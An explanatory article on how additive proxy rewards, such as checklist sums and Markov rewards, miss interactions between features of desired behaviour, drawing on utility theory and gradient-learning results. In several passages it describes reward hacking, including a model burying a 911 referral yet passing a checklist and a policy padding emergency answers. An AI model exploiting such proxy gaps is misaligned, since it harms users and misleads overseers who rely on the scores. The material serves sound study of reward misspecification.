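# Proxy Training Signals That Miss Interactions Between Features of Desired Behaviour

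## What does it mean for a training signal to miss an interaction?

Developers can seldom measure directly what they want from an AI system, so they train it with a proxy, a score that rises with visible signs of good behaviour, such as citing sources or keeping a polite tone. Many of these scores count each sign separately and add up the results. But the value of a behaviour can depend on how its features combine. Statisticians call the part of an outcome that depends on a combination an interaction, and a score that adds up separate signs may miss it.

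For example, when someone describes symptoms that call for an ambulance, a good answer tells them to phone for one and puts that advice where a frightened reader will see it. A concise answer that omits the advice fails, and so does one that gives it only after a page on fluids and rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rewards built from checklists, shows a language model's reply that first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters. A checklist item that requires only a mention of 911 counts that reply as a success. The physicians' criteria in the same study also require the reply to state the emergency referral clearly and not bury it.

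### Rewards, proxies and preferences

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy produces responses, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The true reward is the quantity the designer wants to be high, which in the medical case is something like whether the patient gets help in time. Usually nobody can measure the true reward in full, so training optimises a proxy reward instead.

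Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy until the true reward falls below that of the reference policy, the policy that produced the proxy's data. He illustrates the danger with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food and daughter then turned to gold too. The problem barely arises in chess, he notes, because a designer can write down a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

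For language models the proxy is often a reward model, a network that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs. The judgements tend to be pairwise preferences: a labeller reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, which Van Roy presents as the logit choice model, connects those picks to a score r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

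Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training fits r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P over all the pairs.

This formula allows interactions, since r can be any function that the network can compute, but extra assumptions about r can rule them out. For behaviour that unfolds in steps, Van Roy's version scores a whole sequence by summing the rewards of its steps. This is an additive reward, meaning a sum of separate scores, one per feature, criterion or time step.

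### Main effects and interactions

Let feature a be +1 if the medical answer contains the emergency referral and −1 if it does not. Let feature b be +1 if the answer is short enough that nobody will miss its main point and −1 if it is full of padding. Suppose the true reward is 1 when both features are +1, and 0 otherwise.

| True reward | Padded (b = −1) | Focused (b = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| No referral (a = −1) | 0 | 0 |
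| Referral (a = +1) | 0 | 1 |

The main effect of a feature is the change in reward when only that feature changes, averaged over the other features. The referral adds 0 to a padded answer and 1 to a focused one, so its main effect is 1/2. When features are independent of each other, a marginal correlation (the correlation between one feature and the reward, ignoring everything else) also measures this effect. The size of the interaction is the difference between the referral's two effects in the table, 1 − 0 = 1, which the average hides. If that difference were zero, the reward would be a score for a plus a score for b, and two separate checklist items could reproduce it exactly.

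Any such table has a formula. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every real-valued function of bits coded as +1 and −1 is a sum of products of those bits, in exactly one way. For two bits the sum is

f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₁₂ab

The existence half of the proof uses the product (1 + a)(1 + b)/4, which equals 1 in the cell where both bits are +1 and 0 in the other three. Each of the other cells has a similar product. Multiplying each product by its cell's reward and adding the four results gives f.

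When the bits are uniform and independent, like two fair coins, the constant c₀ is the average reward. The main effect of a is 2c₁, because going from −1 to +1 changes a by 2. The effect of a when b = +1 minus its effect when b = −1 is 4c₁₂. Each coefficient is the average of f multiplied by the matching product, so c₁₂ is the average of f·ab. The products are uncorrelated with each other, so the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding c₀. O'Donnell (2021) defines the weight at degree k as the part of that sum that comes from products of k bits. The weight at degree 1 divided by the total variance is therefore the share of the variance due to main effects, which is also the R² of the best additive fit.

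Whether a reward looks like pure interaction can depend on how its features are coded. With bits coded as 0 and 1, the reward in the table is the product of the two bits, so it looks like pure interaction with no main effects. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) print four sets of main effects and interactions that appear to contradict each other but describe the same function. They resolve this by counting as interaction only the variance that main effects cannot explain. This rule makes the split between main effects and interactions unique, but the split depends on how often each combination of features occurs.

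### Two cases by hand

Suppose laypeople need plain words and clinicians need technical ones. Let a be +1 when the reader is a layperson and b be +1 when the answer is technical, with each −1 otherwise. The reward is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is +1. This is the XOR function, which can be written as (1 − ab)/2. Technical language raises the reward by 1 for clinicians and lowers it by 1 for laypeople, so its average effect is zero. The average effect of a is also zero. All of the reward's variance, 1/4, comes from the product ab. The best additive fit is the constant 1/2, so a reward that scores each bit separately and adds the scores can do no better than giving every answer the same score. XOR is the two-bit case of parity, the function that records whether an odd or even number of chosen bits is on, and parities over many bits are known to be hard for gradient-based learners.

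AND, the function in the medical table, behaves quite differently:

(1 + a)(1 + b)/4 = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4

The three coefficients after the constant are equal, so each term accounts for a third of the reward's variance, which is 3/16. The main effects together account for two thirds, so most of the variation in this reward is visible by looking at one feature at a time.

The main effects' share of the variance shrinks fast as the number of requirements grows. The formula for AND of k bits is the product of k factors (1 + aᵢ)/2, which expands to 2ᵏ terms with the same coefficient, 2⁻ᵏ. One term is the constant, and k of the remaining 2ᵏ − 1 are single bits, so the main effects' share is k/(2ᵏ − 1). This is 43% for three requirements, 16% for five and about 1% for ten. By O'Donnell's expansion of the majority function, main effects account for far more of the variance, three quarters, under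 a softer rule that accepts any two of three criteria.

The 1% figure depends heavily on the coins being fair. With ten fair coins, only one answer in 1,024 meets every requirement. If each of k requirements instead holds independently with probability p, the share is k·pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ), which is 59% for ten requirements that each hold 90% of the time. A competent model that occasionally fails one criterion is closer to this second case. How much of an interaction shows up in marginal correlations depends on both the reward and the data, as the definition of Lengerich and colleagues implies.

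The OR function, where either feature is enough, is 3/4 + a/4 + b/4 − ab/4. Lengerich and colleagues argue that AND and OR are both XOR plus main effects. Because those main effects are identical, a signal that contains only main effects is the same for a task that needs both features and one where either is enough.

### When the best answer changes, and when it does not

It would be easy to conclude that a sum is hopeless for a task like AND. For finding the best answer, it is not. Dropping the product term leaves the best additive fit, 1/4 + a/4 + b/4:

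| Best additive fit | Padded (b = −1) | Focused (b = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| No referral (a = −1) | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Referral (a = +1) | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The answer with both features still comes first. The same is true for any number k of required features, because each feature has a positive coefficient in the additive fit, so the sum is highest when all of them are present. With ten required features, each present independently with probability 1/2, the additive fit misses 99% of the variance but has the same optimum as the true reward. How much variance a proxy misses is therefore a poor guide to whether optimising the proxy will do damage.

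This reassurance depends on the policy being able to reach the top cell. Below that cell, the fit scores an answer with one feature well above an answer with neither, although the true reward of both is zero. Suppose that raising the chance of meeting criterion B takes twice as much effort as raising the chance of meeting criterion A by the same amount, and that the policy has just enough effort to meet A every time. Under an equal-weight sum, the best plan is to always meet A and never meet B, which earns a true reward of zero. Splitting the effort evenly would meet A half the time and B a quarter of the time, so it would meet both in one case out of eight if the two are independent.

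The optimum can move even without any such limit when the interaction is a crossover, meaning that a feature helps in one context and harms in another. (Medical statisticians call this a qualitative interaction.) AND has no crossover, since adding the referral never lowers the reward. XOR is nothing but crossover. Most realistic cases probably lie somewhere between, like this one, where the feature is a long and detailed explanation:

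| True reward | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 2 | 10 |
| Emergency | 8 | 4 |

Detail adds 8 points to a reply to a routine question and subtracts 4 in an emergency. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the main effect of detail is +2, and the best additive fit gives every short answer a score of 5 and every detailed answer a score of 7. A policy that optimises this fit gives detailed answers to every prompt, including emergencies, where short answers are better.

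Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on whether we measure true reward across all contexts or only in emergencies. Compared with a reference policy that writes short and detailed answers equally often, the average true reward rises from 6 to 7 across all contexts, so there is no reward hacking overall. In emergencies it falls from 6 to 4, which does count as reward hacking. A policy that chose the answer length to suit the context would average 9.

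Ordinary validation may not catch this. If emergencies are 5% of prompts, the additive proxy ranks the two answers correctly 95% of the time and gets every emergency wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, warns that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. The main effect of detail, which is its average effect across prompts, also depends on how common emergencies are. It turns negative once they exceed two thirds of prompts, even though the values in the table stay the same.

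### Where an interaction gets lost

A direct test for a missing interaction is to score one answer from each of the four cells and compare the feature's effect in the two contexts. If the effect differs greatly between contexts under the true reward but not under the proxy, there are several possible causes, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The reward formula may have no term for the interaction. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the usual way to turn a checklist into a reward is a weighted sum of verdicts on separate criteria. This sum has a weight for each criterion but none for pairs of criteria, so c₁₂ stays at zero however much data or training is added. To include the interaction, the designer has to change the formula or the criteria. For example, a single criterion for whether the answer states the referral clearly rather than burying it turns the combination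 into one feature, which a weighted sum can reward.

A neural reward model can represent the product term, but training may not learn it, even if the data are adequate. Each example gives a little information about the main effects, so gradient descent can learn those while making slow or no progress on the interaction.

The data may also fail to show the interaction. In the medical table, if labellers never see a padded answer that contains the referral, three cells remain, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. An additive reward fits them perfectly by giving full credit for the referral and none for focus, but it assigns 1 to the unlabelled cell. AND fits the three cells just as well and assigns 0 to the unlabelled one. Statisticians call effects aliased when a set of observations cannot separate them, even if the labels are accurate. Reward models can become poor proxies even when every training label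 is correct, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental problem.

The gap matters during optimisation because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, and a padded answer with a referral now scores as well as the best one. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term reward-model generalization gap for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised policy's responses. Labelling answers from the missing cell would settle the question in this example, but ten two-valued features produce 1,024 cells, and nobody is likely to label answers from all of them.

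Finally, the reward may lack a feature involved in the interaction. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts nine faulty proxies into three groups: those that give the right considerations the wrong relative importance, those that use different considerations to capture the same concept, and those that measure over too narrow a domain. A missing feature is closest to the second group. In the paper's example of wrong relative importance, the true reward is a weighted sum of commute time and acceleration, so a proxy can go badly wrong even when the true reward contains no interaction.

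If the reward model's input doesn't show which prompts are emergencies, the model can learn only the averages from the detail table, 5 for short answers and 7 for detailed ones. Neither a richer formula nor more labels will recover the crossover. The missing feature can also be the labeller's identity. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a preliminary survey, lists ambiguous preferences as a separate category alongside misspecified models and misgeneralization. If half the labellers want technical language, the other half want plain words, and no one records who chose what, the XOR between labeller and answer appears in the training data as an even split between the two styles.

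## Which preferences can a sum of separate scores represent?

Decision analysts encountered the limits of additive scores decades before anyone trained a language model. Their multi-attribute utility theory covers options that differ in several ways at once, such as jobs with different salaries and holidays. It gives the conditions under which a formula that combines one score per attribute can reproduce a person's preferences. Peter Fishburn developed much of the theory of additive utility from the 1960s onwards. The field's best-known textbook, Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, first circulated as a working paper in 1975.

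### A test with two coin flips

A sum of separate scores can represent a person's preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, and not on which levels occur together. This condition is called additive independence.

Offering a person a choice between two coin flips can test whether two attributes interact in that person's preferences. The first flip gives either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. The second gives the best level of one attribute and the worst level of the other, and the coin flip determines which. Under either flip, each attribute has a 50% chance of being at its best, so a person whose utility is a sum must be indifferent, and any preference between the flips is evidence of an interaction.

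The proof is short. Let x₀ and y₀ be the worst levels of the two attributes, and let x and y be any other levels. Indifference means that the two flips have the same expected utility:

½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y)

Utility has no natural zero, so we can set u(x₀, y₀) = 0. Doubling both sides then gives u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), which is a score for x plus a score for y. If the person is indifferent for every x and y, the utility function is a sum. Conversely, if the utility function is a sum, the person is indifferent for every x and y, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each of those averages depends on only one attribute.

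In the medical example, where only a focused answer with the referral gets a reward of 1, the first flip raises the reward by 1/2 on average and the second doesn't change it. If either feature were enough to get the reward, the first flip would still raise it by 1/2 on average, but the second would raise it by 1. The test can therefore distinguish AND from OR, even though their main effects are identical. For two-valued features, the difference between the effects of the two flips is always half the size of the interaction.

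Reinforcement learning involves such choices because a policy is a gamble over responses. Suppose two medical chatbots each include the referral in half of their emergency answers and keep half of their answers focused. In each answer, the first chatbot does both or neither, while the second does exactly one. The first helps half of its users and the second helps nobody, but every additive reward gives them the same average score.

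### Complements and substitutes

Many preferences that fail the coin-flip test still satisfy a weaker condition, utility independence. One attribute is utility independent of another if preferences between gambles on the first do not change with the level of the second. The lecture slides *Multiattribute Utility Theory* use the example of a ticket: a traveller's attitude to a coin flip between morning and afternoon is the same whatever the ticket costs. When each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function has the form

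u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores for the separate attributes, and all three utilities run from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the reverse. The scaling then fixes k. When both attributes are at their best, the formula must give 1, so k₁ + k₂ + k·k₁·k₂ = 1 and

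k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂)

If k is positive, the attributes are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values. For example, if the referral alone is worth 0.3, focus alone is worth 0.2, and both together are worth 1, the combination adds 0.5 and k is about 8.3. Someone with this utility prefers the all-or-nothing coin flip, worth 0.5, to the flip that always yields exactly one attribute, worth 0.25. If k is negative, the attributes are substitutes. If the referral alone is worth 0.7 and focus alone is worth 0.6, k is about −0.71 and the second flip is better, at 0.65 against 0.5. If k is zero, the utility is a plain sum.

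OR is the case where k₁ = k₂ = 1, which gives k = −1. AND has k₁ = k₂ = 0, so k has no finite value. The product term is still well defined because its full coefficient, k·k₁·k₂, equals 1 − k₁ − k₂, which is 1 for AND.

Analysts call this form multiplicative because, whenever k is not zero, it is equivalent to

1 + ku = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂)

With more attributes, the product gains more factors, and a single k still governs every interaction. With six attributes, one parameter covers all 15 pairs, but the pairs must then be all complements or all substitutes. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions that guarantee either this form or a plain sum. There are as many conditions as attributes, and each involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one, so a decision maker can realistically check them. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute problem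 about Mexico City's airport. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that someone who already accepts the multiplicative form can establish whether k is zero with two trade-off judgements, however many attributes there are.

The multiplicative form cannot represent a crossover when k₁ and k₂ lie between 0 and 1. Raising u₁ from 0 to 1 adds k₁ to the overall utility when the second attribute is at its worst, and 1 − k₂ when the second attribute is at its best. Neither amount is negative, so improving an attribute never lowers the overall utility.

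### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Some interactions are a product of the scale on which we measure the outcome. Suppose a grader gives an answer 1 or 4 for accuracy, gives it 1 or 4 for clarity, and multiplies the two scores:

| Product of scores | Unclear (1) | Clear (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate (1) | 1 | 4 |
| Accurate (4) | 4 | 16 |

Clarity adds 3 points to an inaccurate answer and 12 to an accurate one, which is a large interaction. Taking logarithms to base 4 changes the scores in the table to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Clarity now adds 1 point to either answer, so the interaction is gone, but the ranking of the four answers is unchanged.

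Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) distinguishes a value function, which only has to rank outcomes that are certain, from a utility function, whose average has to rank gambles. An increasing transformation never changes a value function's ranking of outcomes, but it can change a utility function's ranking of gambles.

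A system that generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one can use either the product of the scores or its logarithm, since both rank the answers in the same order. The two are not interchangeable when a policy is trained to maximise expected reward. For example, a policy that scores 16 on 40% of prompts and 1 on the rest has a higher average product than a policy that always scores 4 (7 against 4), but a lower average logarithm (0.8 against 1, in base 4). A designer who takes logarithms to make a reward additive therefore also makes the training objective more risk-averse, perhaps without meaning to.

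The change can also go the other way, from a sum to a product. Abbas gives the example of someone who values payments of x in the first year and y in the second as x + βy, where β discounts the later payment. If this person is risk-averse and has an exponential utility for the total, the utility is −e^(−γ(x + βy)), where γ measures the risk aversion. This expression factors into a term for x multiplied by a term for y, so the person's preferences between gambles contain an interaction even though their ranking of guaranteed payments is additive.

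Abbas warns against sums with the example of wealth and breathable air. A weighted sum implies a fixed exchange rate between the two, but the money needed to compensate someone for losing some air depends on how much air they have left. This is a good objection to adding up raw quantities, but a weaker one to adding up curved scores, which allow the exchange rate to vary. In another of Abbas's examples, the value of a level of consumption x and a state of health y is xy^η, where η sets the trade-off between them. Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking and gives log x + η log y, so a sum of separate scores ranks every combination correctly.

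Suppose two features can each be present or absent. If adding either one strictly raises the overall score whether or not the other is present, some increasing transformation of that score removes the interaction. AND narrowly fails this condition because its score is zero unless both features are present. No increasing transformation can break the tie between having neither feature and having only one, so each feature would have to add zero to an exact sum, and the pair would then score no higher than either feature alone. If each feature alone scored even 0.01, a sum could reproduce the ranking.

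An increasing transformation of the rewards cannot remove a crossover, because it never changes which of two outcomes is better. If we squared the earlier rewards for short and detailed answers, or took their logarithms, detail would still help with routine questions and do harm in emergencies. A sum of separate scores cannot represent this pattern, because in a sum each feature moves the score in the same direction in every context.

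The absence of a crossover does not guarantee that a sum will work once features have more than two levels. In this table, better evidence always helps and so does better style:

| True reward | Poor style | Fair style | Good style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Fair evidence | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Strong evidence | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose some sum of an evidence score and a style score ranked all nine cells correctly. Fair evidence plus poor style (2 in the table) must then have a higher sum than weak evidence plus fair style (1), and strong evidence plus fair style (7) must have a higher sum than fair evidence plus good style (6). Adding these two inequalities and cancelling the shared scores shows that strong evidence plus poor style must also have a higher sum than weak evidence plus good style. But the table gives the first combination 4 and the second 5, so no such sum exists.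 Luce and Tukey made this kind of cancellation an axiom of their theory of conjoint measurement in 1964.

### When the learner assumes a sum

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated what happens when a learner assumes that a person's preferences are additive but they are not. In their running example, someone chooses which of two patients should receive a kidney. That person might care more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young, which is an interaction between age and dependents. They also cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", which argues that we cannot always judge an act by adding up the weights of its features, because the weight of one feature can depend on the others.

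Each simulated person chose between pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features, according to a utility function hidden from the learner. In the experiment on interactions, this function included products of two features, and Keswani and colleagues varied the number of features and products. The learner fitted a linear classifier to the differences between the two cases in each pair, so it had one weight per feature and none for products. The researchers measured its accuracy as the share of 1,000 new comparisons it predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people.

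They also compared three ways of choosing the questions. One picked pairs at random. The other two were forms of active learning, which uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The simpler version chose the pair closest to the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions were least certain. The Bayesian version chose the question whose answer was expected to give the most information about the model.

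Accuracy fell as the number of interaction terms grew. When there were far fewer interactions than features, both active methods were more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons. When the mismatch between the person and the learner was large, active and random questions performed about equally well. In a related experiment, the simulated people followed small decision trees of if-then rules. With few features, both active methods did no better than random questions in that experiment, and sometimes did worse.

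This makes sense because active learning chooses questions that will sharpen the learner's estimates of its existing weights, and no answer can sharpen a weight that the learner doesn't have. Keswani and colleagues note that active learning can do no better than the best linear approximation. Choosing questions more carefully is therefore a poor way to make up for a missing product term, although it can still save effort when the preferences are close to additive.

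The researchers built interactions into the simulated people's preferences, so the experiment measures the harm done by wrongly assuming there are none, not how often that assumption is wrong. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) studied real people in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They had fifteen licensed drivers compare pairs of simulated manoeuvres, and fitted each driver's choices with a weighted sum of four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They then added a fifth feature, which a small neural network computed from the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance to another car.

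On 75 held-out comparisons, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. Gains tended to be smallest for drivers whose choices the original sum already predicted well. The four features were clearly not enough for many drivers, but it is hard to know how much of the gain came from interactions. The network could combine its inputs, but it could also change how a single input affected the score, for instance by penalising a small change in heading more sharply than the hand-written feature did.

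### Sums over time

Rewards in reinforcement learning usually add up over time as well as across features. Most methods that learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this assumption with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

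Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from the same starting point, taking into account what can still be achieved after the clip ends. In their grid-world driving task, regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did. Rewards learned using the regret model also led to policies that matched people's interests better.

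In that case a sum over time can still describe the goal, and the error comes from summing over a clip that ends before the consequences arrive. For other goals, no such sum exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning and depend only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state.

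Their central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent acts once in the left state and then once in the right state. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 on the left, and let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards for the same actions on the right, including any discount because they come later.

| Total reward | Action 1 on the right | Action 2 on the right |
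|---|---|---|
| Action 1 on the left | L₁ + R₁ (bad) | L₁ + R₂ (good) |
| Action 2 on the left | L₂ + R₁ (good) | L₂ + R₂ (bad) |

The two good totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two bad totals. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the first sum would be larger than the second, but the sums are equal. This is the same argument as the coin-flip test, applied to time steps instead of attributes. The task is XOR, which a Markov reward can't represent here because it can only add a score for the first step to a score for the second.

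Abel and colleagues state that the task remains inexpressible for every discount factor and every rule for moving between the two states. One proof uses the policy improvement theorem, which says that if a policy is not optimal, we can change its action in a single state without making it worse from any starting point. In this task, changing one action turns a good policy into a bad one. If the good policies are strictly better than the bad ones, no such change can exist, so both good policies must be optimal from every starting point. But then both actions are optimal in both states, so the bad policies are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption that they are worse.

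A designer could still get one of the good policies by choosing between them arbitrarily. Giving 1 point for action 1 on the left and 1 point for action 2 on the right makes that combination the unique best. But the other good policy then gets 0 points, while each bad policy gets 1 (ignoring discounting). In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm that any deterministic policy whose choice depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. But they argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, and the result then depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies.

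### What counts as expressing a task

Whether a reward expresses a task depends on what we mean by a task, and Abel and colleagues consider three definitions. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The strict version requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. The looser version lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The second definition is a partial ordering of policies, which can rank excellent policies above tolerable ones and leave some pairs unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, the task might be to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or else reach a subgoal in under twenty. No Markov reward can express the XOR task under any of the three definitions.

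The two versions of the first definition give different results when every policy is acceptable except taking action 2 in both states. Giving action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in each state ranks the unacceptable policy last, which satisfies the looser version. The strict version also requires all acceptable policies to tie, so switching to action 2 in one state must leave the total unchanged. Switching in both states then leaves it unchanged too, so the unacceptable policy ties with the others and the strict version fails. As with AND, a sum can order the outcomes usefully but can't reproduce the ties.

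They also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. To calculate a policy's value, you multiply the reward for each state-action pair by the expected number of visits to that pair, discounting later visits, and add up the results. The visit counts don't depend on the reward, so a requirement such as "policy A must have a higher value than policy B" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm uses linear programming, which can solve a large set of these inequalities efficiently.

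Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm lists the fringe, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then looks for a reward that gives all acceptable policies equal value and makes them beat every fringe policy by the largest possible margin, ε. A Markov reward can express the task only if the largest possible ε is positive, in which case the algorithm finds one. Checking the fringe is enough because any sequence of single-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through the fringe.

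In the XOR task, the fringe is the two bad policies. Each must have a value at least ε below the value shared by the good policies, so the bad values must sum to at least 2ε less than the good values. Since the two sums are equal, ε cannot be positive.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by running the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they caution that these trends may be specific to their environments. Random sets are probably a harsh test, since the policies a designer would accept usually have something in common. But some natural tasks are also inexpressible, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

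### Further limits, and a richer state

Designers often want to combine several rewards in some way other than adding them up. They may want to maximise the lowest reward, maximise one while keeping another above a threshold, or give one strict priority over the others. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in degenerate cases, none of these three objectives meets that condition.

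A one-step example shows why a single reward can't always represent the goal of maximising the smaller of two average rewards. Suppose one action scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and the other does the opposite. A policy that takes the first action with probability p has an average safety reward of p and an average helpfulness reward of 1 − p. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2. A single reward that gives r₁ for the first action and r₂ for the second has an average of pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 unless r₁ = r₂, in which case every policy ties. No single reward therefore ranks the even mixture above all other policies.

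Skalse and Abate also show that Markov rewards cannot express most attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. The usual model applies a curved function to the total reward, but they prove that no Markov reward has the same effect. Markov rewards also typically cannot express a third group of tasks, which concern what the agent could have done. One example is the instruction to remain able to return to the starting state.

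The XOR result depends on a state that doesn't record which action the agent took earlier. Suppose the right-hand state comes in two versions, one for agents that took action 1 on the left and one for agents that took action 2. A Markov reward can then give a point for action 2 in the first version and for action 1 in the second, which rewards exactly the behaviour the designer wanted. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards based on history can express more preferences, but they hold the state fixed, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

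Ten steps with two actions each have 1,024 possible histories. But a task that depends only on whether the agent has used action 1 an even number of times needs one bit of memory, however many steps there are. The richer state is therefore small if the designer knows which fact about the past matters, but may be very large otherwise.

The same method can handle attitudes to risk in a task with a definite end. The state keeps a running total, and the agent receives a curved function of that total as a single reward at the end. The method does not help with maximising the worst of several average rewards. The one-step example has no past to record, and the conflict is between averages over many runs, which cannot be observed within a single run.

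Language models usually have the richer state already. When a model writes an answer, its state at each step is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so a reward for the finished answer can be any function of that text, including the XOR of two features. The Markov property does not require such a reward to be additive. If it is additive, that is because the designer chose an additive formula or the reward model learned an additive function.

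## Why does gradient training fail when no single feature is informative?

A neural reward model can represent XOR, but training has to find weights that do so. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss (the training error) changes with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When no single feature correlates with the reward, the gradient may contain almost no information about which features matter.

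### XOR by hand

Let y be the XOR reward, with all four combinations of a and b equally common. A linear model predicts f = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, and the loss is the average of ½(f − y)². The derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is the average of (f − y)·a, and the derivative with respect to w₂ is the average of (f − y)·b. If w₀ starts at ½ and the other weights start at zero, the model predicts ½ for everything:

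| a | b | y | f − y | (f − y)·a | (f − y)·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the weights start at zero, each example produces a nonzero gradient, but these gradients cancel exactly when summed. Starting from other weights doesn't help, because the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ always equals w₁, so gradient descent shrinks w₁ back to zero.

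Pairwise preferences lead to the same result. In a linear Bradley–Terry model with all weights at zero, a feature's gradient is −½ times the average difference in that feature between the chosen and rejected answers. If clinicians and laypeople want opposite styles and are equally common, the average difference in technical language is zero, so its gradient is also zero.

Adding the product ab as an input to the linear model, with weight w₁₂, makes the interaction easy to learn. The average of (f − y)·ab is ½, so descent immediately starts moving w₁₂ towards −½, the correct value. But d features have 2ᵈ possible products, counting single features and the constant, and a network given only the raw features has to learn which one matters.

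### How little the gradient reveals

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) quantified this difficulty for parities in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. The target is the parity of an unknown subset of d fair, independent bits, so there are 2ᵈ candidates. They prove that, for any network with any weights, the gradient of the average loss has variance at most G²/2ᵈ across the candidate targets, where G² bounds how sensitive the network's output is to its weights.

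For squared loss, the bound follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight. This derivative is the average of (p − h)·g, where p is the network's output, h is the target and g is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Only the average of h·g depends on the target. This average is the coefficient of h when we write g as a sum of parities, and the squares of all 2ᵈ coefficients add up to the average of g². The mean squared coefficient is therefore the average of g² divided by 2ᵈ, and summing this over all the weights gives the bound.

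The gradient for a typical candidate differs from the mean gradient by at most about G/32,768 with 30 bits and G/10¹⁵ with 100 bits. The network therefore receives almost the same update whichever parity produced the labels. The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider could help only if it made G enormous.

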